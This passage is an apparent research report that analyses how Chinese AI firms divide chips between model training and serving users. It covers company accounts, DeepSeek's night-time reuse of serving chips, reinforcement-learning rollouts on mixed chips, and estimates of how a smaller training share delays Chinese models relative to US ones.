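Other companies also serve the start-ups' models. Lau said WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of almost all of China's open models. Tencent runs some of these models on its own chips and pays their developers for access to others. If Tencent runs a Z.ai model on its own chips, Z.ai has paid for the training and Tencent pays for the inference. Z.ai's accounts therefore understate the inference share, while the use of Tencent's chips overstates it. Finding the split for China as a whole would require adding the two companies' figures together.

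Hyperscalers also use chips for work that the start-ups don't have. Tencent needs them for its cloud customers and for choosing which advertisements and videos to show more than a billion WeChat users. The start-ups raised money from investors mainly to develop models. It is therefore quite possible that serving took most of Alibaba's computing power while development took most of Z.ai's.

The start-ups' figures are easier to interpret because these companies rent their computing power. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, and by 2025 Z.ai's five largest suppliers were all cloud companies. Accountants can therefore assign the start-ups' computing bills to research or to sales, whereas a hyperscaler buys chips and spreads their cost over several years and many departments.

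### Market estimates of the inference share

An unnamed industry expert told investors that the start-up Moonshot's ratio of training to inference for Kimi had reached 1:3 in the first half of 2026, according to 财经网. That would put inference at 75%, three times the share calculated above for Z.ai in the same six months. Kimi may have served far more users relative to its research budget than Z.ai did, but the two figures may also count different things.

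Z.ai's ratio of training to serving costs depends heavily on what counts as training. On the assumptions above, the company spent about 1,760 million yuan on R&D compute and 622 million on serving. If all R&D compute counts as training, the ratio is almost 3:1. If only final runs count, and they still took 12.3% of R&D compute, training cost about 216 million yuan and the ratio is about 1:3. This is the same as the expert's figure for Kimi, but he did not say which definition he was using.

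The unit matters as well. Suppose a company trains on 1,000 H100s and serves users with 3,000 H20s.

| What is counted | Training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 989,000 trillion | 444,000 trillion | 31% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 TB/s | 12,000 TB/s | 78% |

Inference uses three quarters of this company's chips, but those chips provide less than a third of its arithmetic speed. Counting servers would give roughly the same result as counting chips, so it would also exaggerate inference wherever companies use weaker chips for it. A share of one year's sales can exaggerate inference too. If the company already owned the H100s and bought only H20s this year, inference would account for all its purchases, even though the company was training as much as before. Sales figures for China also leave out training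 abroad, where 财经网 reported that Chinese companies had done most of their largest pre-training runs.

Forecasts by market research firms mostly concern demand. In September 2026 the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur predicted that the number of AI agents in daily use worldwide would rise from 79.4 million in 2026 to 2.2 billion in 2030. This suggests much more inference, but the figure is a worldwide count of software, so one can't derive from it how China's chips are divided. The expert who gave the Kimi ratio was also judging demand, not measuring how chips were used. He said his group had expected demand for inference to overtake demand for training in 2027, but found in the second half of 2026 that it was growing much faster than they had imagined.

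Any estimate of inference's share of China's computing power has to rely on what buyers or sellers say the servers are for, or on a model of demand. Such estimates can reasonably support the view that inference is growing faster than training, but they are too imprecise to establish how much faster, and they are not evidence that training has shrunk.

### Qwen's reallocation at Spring Festival

During the Spring Festival in February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work to free up computing power, possibly for training. The AI-generated digest of Caixin's story contains two descriptions of the episode. According to one, Qwen rationed resources internally to prioritise training. According to the other, the aim was to free up computing power "for AI models", which could mean either training or serving users. Serving is plausible because ByteDance was switching off a Doubao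 feature during the same holiday to prevent failures.

The only description that gives a purpose for the reallocation mentions training. This is weak evidence, because an AI-generated summary can easily turn "models" into "model training". The reallocation probably still favoured training, and the episode should not count as a case of Qwen giving up training to serve users. Either way, the computing power came from other internal work.

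Tencent reportedly paused training Hunyuan in February 2025 to free chips for running DeepSeek's model. This is a much clearer example of a company moving chips from training to inference. If both reports are right, a company short of chips may move them in either direction, depending on whether serving users or training its next model is more urgent.

### Why capital expenditure cannot show the split

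Companies publish capital expenditure more regularly than any other figure, but it doesn't show how they divide their computing power, because a chip costs the same whether it trains a model or serves one. Lau compared Tencent's AI investment to building a factory, according to 王, and said the company could use the finished infrastructure both to train later models and to generate tokens. Tencent also groups these purposes together in its accounts. It said its advance payments for computing power would support upgrades to its Hy models, inference for WorkBuddy, AI features in its other products, and cloud customers, according to 李's *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (2026). It gave no amount for any of the four.

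Spending also depends on which chips a company can get. Tencent's capital expenditure fell 24% in the third quarter of 2025, to 13 billion yuan, and managers attributed the drop to the supply of AI chips, not a change of strategy, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. A year later, capital expenditure was more than six times as high. Neither figure shows whether Tencent was training more or less.

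Much of the computing power that companies use doesn't appear in their capital expenditure because they rent it. 财经网 reported that ByteDance rents 60% to 70% of its computing power. It also described a data centre in the western Chinese city of Qingyang that had about 30,000 H100s and counted ByteDance and Alibaba as its largest customers.

The timing of payments adds to the confusion. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reported that Tencent recorded capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 but paid out only 65.1 billion. The 86 billion yuan it paid in advance for computing power appeared separately, in its operating cash flow. Mitchell said that Tencent was withdrawing from some of these prepaid contracts because of the recent changes, and that money might flow back in some quarters. Tencent may therefore never use some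 of the computing power it had paid for by September, either for training or for inference.

### The evidence by source

| Evidence | What it measures | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, January 2026 (ChinaTalk) | An insider's remark about "delivery" and research, without numbers | Probably mostly serving |
| Tencent, 2025 (Sun) | Stated priorities | Own products and training before cloud customers |
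| Tencent, third quarter of 2026 (卫夕指北) | Stated reallocation, without amounts | More for cloud customers, who may train or serve |
| Tencent's profits, third quarter of 2026 | Rough calculation from its accounts | Developing AI products cost more than serving them |
| Researchers, November 2026 (财经网) | Four anonymous interviews | Large companies could still train; experiments were short of chips |
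| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Disclosed spending | 79% development, 21% inference |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Disclosed spending | 95% development, 5% inference |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 (李) | Calculation from its accounts | Inference up to about a quarter; spending on both grew |
| Kimi, first half of 2026 (财经网) | An unnamed expert's ratio, with no definition | 75% inference |
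| Qwen, February 2026 (Caixin) | AI-generated digest of a news story | Weakly towards training |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | Estimate from press reports | 60% development, 40% inference |
| Capital expenditure | Purchases of chips, buildings and other equipment | None |

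## Moving the same chips between serving and training

A company that buys chips for inference can still use some of them to develop models. It can hand them to researchers at night, when fewer people use its services, or use them for the parts of training that consist of inference. Better serving software can also free chips altogether. How much this helps depends mainly on where the spare chips are and how long they stay free.

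### Serving by day, research by night

In early 2025 DeepSeek described how it did this, in an overview reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. During the day it served its V3 and R1 models on all its nodes, which are servers with eight H800s each. At night it served them on fewer nodes and gave the others to research and training. The overview includes figures for the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025:

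| | Nodes | H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Serving at the peak | 278 | 2,224 |
| Serving on average | 226.75 | 1,814 |
| Free on average (calculated) | 51.25 | 410 |

The average matches DeepSeek's stated cost. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), serving cost $87,072 a day at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, which is exactly the daily rent for 1,814 chips.

Research therefore got at most about 18% of the serving chips' time, or 9,840 chip-hours a day. If all of that fell within eight hours, about 1,230 chips would be free each night. Most experiments need far fewer. But if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed for those eight hours a night, they would take more than six months to train a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the run would have to stop every morning.

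DeepSeek has since made it easier to interrupt work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a scheduler for the company's whole cluster that can stop any task at any time to free chips for more urgent ones. When it interrupts a rollout, the software saves the KV cache and every token written so far, and later continues from the same point. Restarting the rollout would waste computation and bias the training toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption.

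Demand still seems to follow office hours. From 17 August 2026, DeepSeek charged more for access to its models from 9 am to noon and from 2 pm to 6 pm Beijing time, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). The peak price was double the normal one, and six days later DeepSeek dropped it at weekends (TMTPost's *DeepSeek API计费调整，周末统一按低谷时段价格计费* (2026)), leaving 35 peak hours in a 168-hour week. Prices are indirect evidence of load, but Zheng Zheng, the network company manager quoted earlier, also said in November that chips were little used at night.

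The quiet period at night may nevertheless be getting busier. Agents can keep working after their users go home. Peak prices also give customers a reason to move less urgent work to the night, and DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares them to electricity pricing. Foreign customers add to demand at night too, because the American working day falls during the Chinese night. Wu and colleagues note that MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai, so MiniMax probably has much less spare capacity at night.

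### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

Reinforcement learning repeats the same few steps many times. In the set-up used by Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, one round goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, which makes 8,192 rollouts.
2. A grader scores them, for example by running the code the model wrote. This happens mostly on ordinary processors.
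3. A separate group of chips uses the scores to adjust the parameters.
4. These chips send the new parameters to the ones that generate rollouts, and the next round begins.

The first step is inference. Only the third needs the backward pass.

By the rules given at the start, generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so rollouts should account for about a quarter of the arithmetic. They take much more of the time. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured more than 70% on 16 H800s with Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Rollouts take this long because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units waiting for memory, and because a few very long rollouts hold up the rest. Three quarters of the rollouts finished within the first 30% of the rollout stage.

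Generation's share of the arithmetic can also rise. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so some methods discard them and generate more. In one training run, Gao and colleagues found a round that generated 5.7 times as many answers as the batch required. At that ratio, generation would take about two thirds of the arithmetic.

### Rollouts on H20s and Chinese chips

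In the simplest arrangement, the same chips generate all the rollouts and then update the parameters. *TIDE* (2026) also keeps both jobs on the same chips, but lets chips that finish generating early start training on completed groups of answers. In asynchronous systems, one group of chips keeps generating, with parameters that may be slightly out of date, while another group trains. The two groups exchange only finished rollouts and new parameters, so they can be different types of chips joined by a fairly slow connection.

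The H20 is better suited to generating rollouts than to training. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generated rollouts on H20s and updated the model's parameters on H800s. Per token, rollouts were 2.7 times cheaper on the H20, while training was 3.1 times cheaper on the H800. For the same total rent, the mixed cluster trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone.

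They also compared clusters of roughly equal speed:

| Model size | 24 H800s, $126.72 an hour | 8 H800s and 24 H20s, $86.64 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 18,400 tokens/s | 17,900 tokens/s |
| 7 billion | 5,980 tokens/s | 6,000 tokens/s |
| 14 billion | 2,160 tokens/s | 2,300 tokens/s |

(The mix of chips is calculated from the hourly prices.) In effect, 24 H20s replaced 16 H800s. A company with spare H20s could free two H800s for other training for every three H20s it used this way.

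Yan and colleagues found that five H20s trained more slowly than one H800, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of coordinating more chips. They listed the H800's peak speed as 756 trillion operations a second, but Li and colleagues give 989 trillion. By Li's figure, five H20s together have only three quarters of the H800's peak speed, so the result is less surprising.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at StepFun, added Chinese chips, spreading rollouts across H800s, Huawei's A910X and the BI-V150 from Iluvatar, one of ByteDance's suppliers. They kept all parameter updates on H800s. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

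| | BI-V150 | A910X | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 96 trillion | 313 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.80 TB/s | 1.94 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Cost per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| Operations per second for each dollar of hourly cost | 436 trillion | 467 trillion | 495 trillion |
| Bandwidth for each dollar of hourly cost | 3.6 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s | 1.7 TB/s |

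Per dollar, all three chips provide similar arithmetic speed, but the BI-V150 provides more than twice the H800's memory bandwidth. Cheap chips are therefore good value for rollouts, even though each one is slow. The system gave the longest rollouts to the H800s and large batches of short ones to the cheaper chips. A pool of only Chinese chips produced the most tokens per dollar.

In the headline result, this way of assigning work produced up to 48% more tokens per second than other schedulers. That figure does not compare Chinese chips with Nvidia's. The tests on mixed chips used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and the check on training quality covered 30 rounds.

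All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones. Weak chips may also handle agent tasks less well than maths problems. In Gao and colleagues' tests with agents, 77% to 86% of the tokens were prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic unless the server can reuse a cache. Still, the results fit Wu and colleagues' guess that domestic chips already have a role in the later stages of training.

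### Rollouts on chips that are serving users

A company can use its serving chips for training during the day as well as at night. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight H800s, the chips used an average of only 18.9% of their computing capacity. Operators keep chips in reserve for bursts of requests, which can last only seconds.

The ROSE system keeps two models on each serving chip, one for users and one for reinforcement learning rollouts. Users' requests come first, and the rollouts give up memory and computing time whenever traffic rises. With 16 to 64 serving chips in addition to its own, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of chips, and answers to users stayed within their time limits.

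The serving chips may be in another data centre, so sending them new parameters every round can take more time than running rollouts on them saves. In ROSE's tests, the transfer took up to 145 seconds even on a 400-gigabit connection. But a round of reinforcement learning leaves more than 95% of the stored parameter values unchanged. By sending only the changes, ROSE reduced the transfer to under 20 seconds on a 20-gigabit connection. In Yan and colleagues' mixed cluster, which did not use this method, updating the rollout chips took 13.5% of the total time.

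### Synthetic data

Companies also use models to write training material, such as worked solutions, programs or rewritten web pages, for other models. This is inference too, although Epoch AI counts it as R&D compute. This work fits into the chips' spare time more easily than rollouts do, because the model that writes the text doesn't change and so doesn't need new parameters. No user is waiting for the result, and groups of chips in different cities can each generate a share of the text.

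DeepSeek's spare capacity in 2025 would have been much more useful for generating training text than for pre-training. An H800 in its serving system generated about 1,850 tokens a second. At that speed, 9,840 chip-hours a day would produce about 65 billion tokens, or a trillion in just over two weeks. This estimate leaves out prefill and the work of filtering out bad text.

### Alibaba's 82% saving

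Better software can reduce the number of chips a service needs. The best-known Chinese example is Alibaba's Aegaeon, which cut the number of GPUs serving one group of models by 82%. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's design for Model Studio, where most models get very few requests. In the paper's data, 94% of the 779 models received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

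The obvious remedy is to let several models share a chip and load each one when someone needs it. Earlier systems did this, but switched models only after finishing an answer. How many chips they need depends on how many models are busy at once:

busy models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

If 100 models (M) each receive 0.037 requests a second (λ) and an answer takes about 17 seconds (T), around 47 models are busy at any moment. A chip can then serve only about two models, even though all 100 together receive fewer than four requests a second.

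Aegaeon can switch models after any token. It pauses one answer, moves its KV cache to the server's main memory, loads another model and generates part of an answer with it before switching back. Users may not notice the pauses, because the system can generate text faster than it has to deliver it and send the surplus during them. Switching takes less than about a second for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and one chip served up to seven models in the tests.

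The 82% reduction in GPUs comes from a trial in Model Studio, where Aegaeon served 47 models on 213 H20s instead of the 1,192 Alibaba had used before. Twenty-eight of the models had 1.8 to 7 billion parameters and the other 19 had 32 to 72 billion. Over 70 hours, average GPU utilisation was 48%, compared with 13% to 34% before.

The trial saved 979 chips, about 3% of the 30,000. If Alibaba achieved the same saving on all its rarely used models, it would free about 4,350 chips, or 15%. The method does much less for popular models, whose chips are already busy. Together, the 979 H20s have the peak arithmetic speed of about 150 H100s, and the trial ran in a cluster spread over more than one region. The freed chips would therefore be far more useful for rollouts than for pre-training, which needs closely linked chips.

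### Short idle periods at Ant Group

A year later Ant Group calculated how much time its serving chips could spend on other jobs. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that moves an idle model into the server's main memory, which frees the chip for other work. The software brings the model back in about four seconds, whereas loading a large model from scratch takes more than four minutes.

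They replayed a week of requests to little-used models on 1,100 H20s. In theory, up to 38% of the chips' time was available for other jobs, equivalent to 417 H20s. If a restart had taken four minutes, less than 8% would have been available, because users would have had to wait too long. The 38% is an upper bound because it assumes that suitable work is always waiting and that all the chips of a service are idle at the same time.

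Half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, but periods of more than an hour made up 59% of the idle time. Each chip went back to serving users about 99 times a day. A batch of rollouts can tolerate these interruptions if the software saves its progress. In a test on one eight-chip server, pausing jobs produced 22% more tokens than cancelling and restarting them. A pre-training run across hundreds of such chips would lose one of them almost as soon as it started. Shi and colleagues designed the system for rollouts as well as batch jobs, but have not yet tested the rollout part from end to end.

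They found about 3,000 more H20-class cards assigned to models that received no requests. Ant Group kept these models loaded for later tests or in case it needed to go back to an older version. The study deliberately selected little-used services, so the figures don't describe the company's whole fleet. Still, they show that a company can leave thousands of chips idle even in a country that is short of them.

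### Whether the savings reach training

A company that frees serving chips may use them to serve more people. An 82% saving in chips lets the same number do 5.6 times as much work. Alibaba Cloud says in its account of Aegaeon that calls to models in Model Studio rose fifteen-fold in a year. Even if the saving had applied to every model there, that growth would have used it up, unless other improvements greatly reduced the computing each call needed.

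DeepSeek's prices show how quickly spare capacity can disappear. In May 2026 the company permanently cut the price of access to V4 by 75%, and weeks later it announced the surcharge for peak hours (Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). The planned peak price for V4 Pro was $1.77 per million output tokens, but TMTPost reported that it had reached 27 yuan (about $4) by late August. The price cut was probably not the only reason for the extra demand, since agent use was growing quickly everywhere. But cheaper serving leaves more chips for training only if a company limits how much it serves.

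### What counts as training

Rollouts and nightly changes in chip use make any single figure for a company's training share hard to interpret. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips. During the day, 600 serve users, 250 generate rollouts and synthetic data, and 150 do pre-training and parameter updates. For eight hours each night, 200 of the serving chips switch to generating rollouts.

| What is counted as training | Share of chips |
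|---|---|
| Pre-training and parameter updates only | 15% |
| All work on developing models, by day | 40% |
| All work on developing models, at night | 60% |
| All work on developing models, 24-hour average | 47% |

The company could truthfully report any of these figures. It could also raise the last three by doing more reinforcement learning, without adding chips to pre-training.

Companies are likely to record rollouts as research spending, because no customer pays for them. People describing chip purchases may instead count them as inference. When Reuters' sources said that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's workstation cards mainly for inference, they may have included cards that will be used to generate rollouts for training the next model.

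## What the split means for the pace of Chinese frontier models

The computing power a company uses for training can grow even while training's share of the total falls, but the next model will still arrive later than it would if the share had stayed the same. The length of the delay depends mainly on how far the share falls and how quickly the total grows.

### How long a smaller training share delays a model

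Training compute equals total computing power multiplied by the share used for training. Suppose the total triples every year and the training share halves once, from 50% to 25%. Training compute then grows only 1.5 times that year (3 × ½) and triples every year afterwards. The company still reaches every level of training compute it would have reached before, but later. The delay, d, is the time its total computing power takes to double:

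3^d = 2, so d = ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

For other numbers, the delay in years is ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln(annual growth factor of the total). All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Total computing power | Training share | Training compute | Delay compared with a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | Halves once | × 1.5 that year, then × 3 | 7.6 months, once |
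| Triples each year | Halves every year | × 1.5 every year | 7.6 months more each year |
| Doubles each year | Halves once | Unchanged that year, then × 2 | 12 months, once |
| Grows by half each year | Halves once | Falls by a quarter that year, then × 1.5 | 20.5 months, once |

Training's share of compute can't halve every year for long. Three halvings would take it from 50% to about 6%, and the company would soon have no competitive model to serve. Slower growth in total compute is a more realistic danger. It lengthens the delay caused by any loss of share, and it reduces training compute even when the share stays constant. At a constant share, a company whose total doubles each year instead of tripling has a third less training compute after one year than it would have had, and the shortfall grows every year after that.

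According to the industry ministry, China's total AI computing capacity grew about 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026. At that rate, one halving would cause a delay of about eight months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would make the delay about nine months. Neither figure measures a single company's growth. Alibaba expects supply in China to be tighter in 2027 and 2028.

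A delay in training compute also causes a shorter delay in model capabilities, because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. A company that triples its computing power each year and also gains efficiency at that rate raises its effective training compute 5.6-fold a year, so halving the share used for training once delays it by less than five months.

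That calculation has two weak points. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a few hundred thousand times fewer than training a Chinese flagship model takes, and efficiency may improve at a different rate at the flagship's scale. The calculation also depends on efficiency continuing to improve as before, but a company with less computing power for research can run fewer of the experiments that improve it.

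These delays are relative to the company's own earlier path. Whether it also falls further behind American companies depends on how their training compute changes, and they also have to serve more users. Anthropic already spent an estimated 40% of its computing budget on inference in 2025.

### Training compute of Chinese and American flagships

The technical reports for four flagship models from late 2024 and 2025 give the number of both active parameters and pre-training tokens, so the rule of 6 operations per active parameter per token applies directly. When Moonshot launched its 2026 flagship, Kimi K3, it had not published the number of active parameters, so the table gives a range for that model based on assumptions.

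| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 50 to 100 billion, assumed | 20 to 40 trillion, assumed | 0.6 to 2.4 × 10^25 |

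The calculation agrees with the estimate of 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The two are comparable because R1 is V3 with some further training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to *Kimi K3* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. If K3 uses about 3% of them for each token, as K2 did, it has about 90 billion active parameters, near the top of the assumed range.

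On these assumptions, Moonshot's final training run grew two- to eightfold in a year. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese companies train less than they used to, at least for their flagship models. But Moonshot probably did much of that training outside China. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing K3.

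American runs are larger, but the figures for them are even less certain. Epoch AI speculatively guesses that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 competed with, took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, about ten times its figure for R1. On 4 December 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). They included some models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

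Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, thought Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10^26, and used a guess of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5. K3's training compute would then be 4 to 17 times below the 10^26 ceiling for most Anthropic models and 13 to 50 times below the guess for Fable 5.

### The capability gap in months

The best-documented measure of the gap uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. It borrows a method from school testing that estimates how able a pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time. In the usual form of the method,

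expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting all the values together accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, and a model doesn't need a result on every test. The gap in months is how long ago American models reached the best Chinese model's current score. By this method, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

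The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied it to Kimi K3 just after the model's launch in July. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from about 154 to 158. That placed it between two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. Comparing the two countries' trend lines, which depend less on any one model's release date, gave a lag of 6.1 months.

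| Measure | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2026 | 7 |
| ECI, Kimi K3 and the nearest US models (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines (scaling01) | July 2026 | 6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| "Progress Index v1", Kimi K3.1 Pro (EconoTimes) | December 2026 | about 3 |

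The gap is much smaller on Artificial Analysis' index mainly because of the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and Chinese developers have concentrated on both. The newest figure, from December, places Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind a closed American model on one index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis' index. The ECI figures from July are older, but their method is much clearer.

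The gap also varies by subject. In British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the overall performance gap in October at a record low of about 3%. This percentage is hard to compare with the other figures because a 3% difference can represent a few weeks of progress on an easy test and a year on a hard one.

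The gap is also smaller when measured by how long ago American models had the same score than by how long China needs to catch up. By July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in late December, almost nine months after the announcement. The trend for all Chinese models pointed to eleven months.

American models have since improved quickly. Fable 5 scored 160 on the ECI in June, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. A 14-point gain normally takes a year, according to Epoch AI. If Moonshot kept improving from K3's score at the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 calculated, it would match Fable 5.2 in about November 2027, a year after that model came out. This extrapolates from a preliminary score, and K3.1 Pro may have put Moonshot ahead of its trend. Still, the gap could widen even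 if Chinese models kept improving at the same pace.

Expert estimates fall in the same range. Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in November, in *America and China*, written for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months after the new restrictions.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

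Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. One source said that Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new American restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could increase to twelve or more if the company lost all its computing power abroad. KIberblick calculated that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until the middle of 2027.

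The source gave a different main reason for the earlier delay. GLM-5.5 had been held up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The dates support that account. The American rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November, and a model due that month should have been nearly finished by then. The rule can therefore explain a further delay into 2027, but it is unlikely to explain the original one.

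The model's size may be another reason. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai based its latest release. Training it would take four times as much computation if the proportion of active parameters and the amount of data were the same. Z.ai did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Neither company stopped releasing models. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and says matches models with two to three trillion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro, announced in October, as K3 with further post-training (the stages after pre-training, including reinforcement learning). K3.1 Pro still beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. Updates like these need no new pre-training run, and much of the work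 consists of rollouts, which weaker chips can generate. Models can therefore improve even when the intervals between flagships grow longer, though how much a company can keep adding to the same pre-trained model is uncertain.

### Lost chips abroad and growing demand at home

Nobody quoted in the Reuters story blamed the delays on serving demand, but that is weak evidence that serving demand played no part. A company's staff would notice a sudden loss of rented chips more readily than a gradual shift of capacity to users, and they also had reason to want attention on the American measures.

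*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching K3 because it did not have enough computing power. K3 also takes a lot of computation to serve. Artificial Analysis found that it cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and needed almost an hour for an average office task. A more capable model can therefore worsen the shortage of chips for training its successor. But turning subscribers away suggests that Moonshot did not use all its chips for serving.

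Z.ai's accounts allow a rough estimate of the delay caused by serving alone. Development fell from 95% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2025 to about 74% in the first half of 2026. By the formula above, that shift causes a delay of 2.7 months if total computing power triples each year. Z.ai's total spending on computing grew only about 1.8-fold, and at that rate the delay is five months. Higher chip prices probably made computing power grow more slowly than spending, which would lengthen the delay.

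If the time between Moonshot's releases depended only on how fast it could do a fixed amount of training work, then for the loss of its overseas chips alone to double that time, those chips would have to be doing at least half of the work. Part of the time surely goes to planning, testing and preparing data, which take equally long however many chips there are, so the share of training done abroad would have to be even larger.

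The two causes also make each other worse. The hypothetical company in the section on training abroad had 150 units of computing power in China and rented 80 more abroad. The table shows how much it would have left for training under low and high user demand, before it moved any chips from serving back to training.

| Computing power used for serving | With the rented chips | Without the rented chips |
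|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 180 units for training | 100 units for training |
| 135 units | 95 units for training | 15 units for training |

If the company's total computing power triples each year, the growth in serving alone cuts the computing power available for training from 180 units to 95, a delay of seven months. Losing the rented chips alone cuts it from 180 to 100, a delay of a little over six months. Both together delay training by 27 months, because once serving has grown, the rented chips provide most of the computing power left for training.

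A real company would not accept that. In the earlier example, the company cut serving from 135 units to 105, which left 45 for training and resulted in a 15-month delay. How long the American rule delays a company therefore depends on how much it is willing to cut service to users, so we can't attribute a fixed number of months to the rule and the rest to demand.

A training run of K3's assumed size would take about eight months to two and a half years on the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

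### Why fewer experiments could slow progress

Losing half the chips for a final training run delays one model, but the same loss of chips for experiments slows the discovery of better methods, and that delay grows for as long as the shortage lasts.

One attempt to put a number on this is in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

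speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

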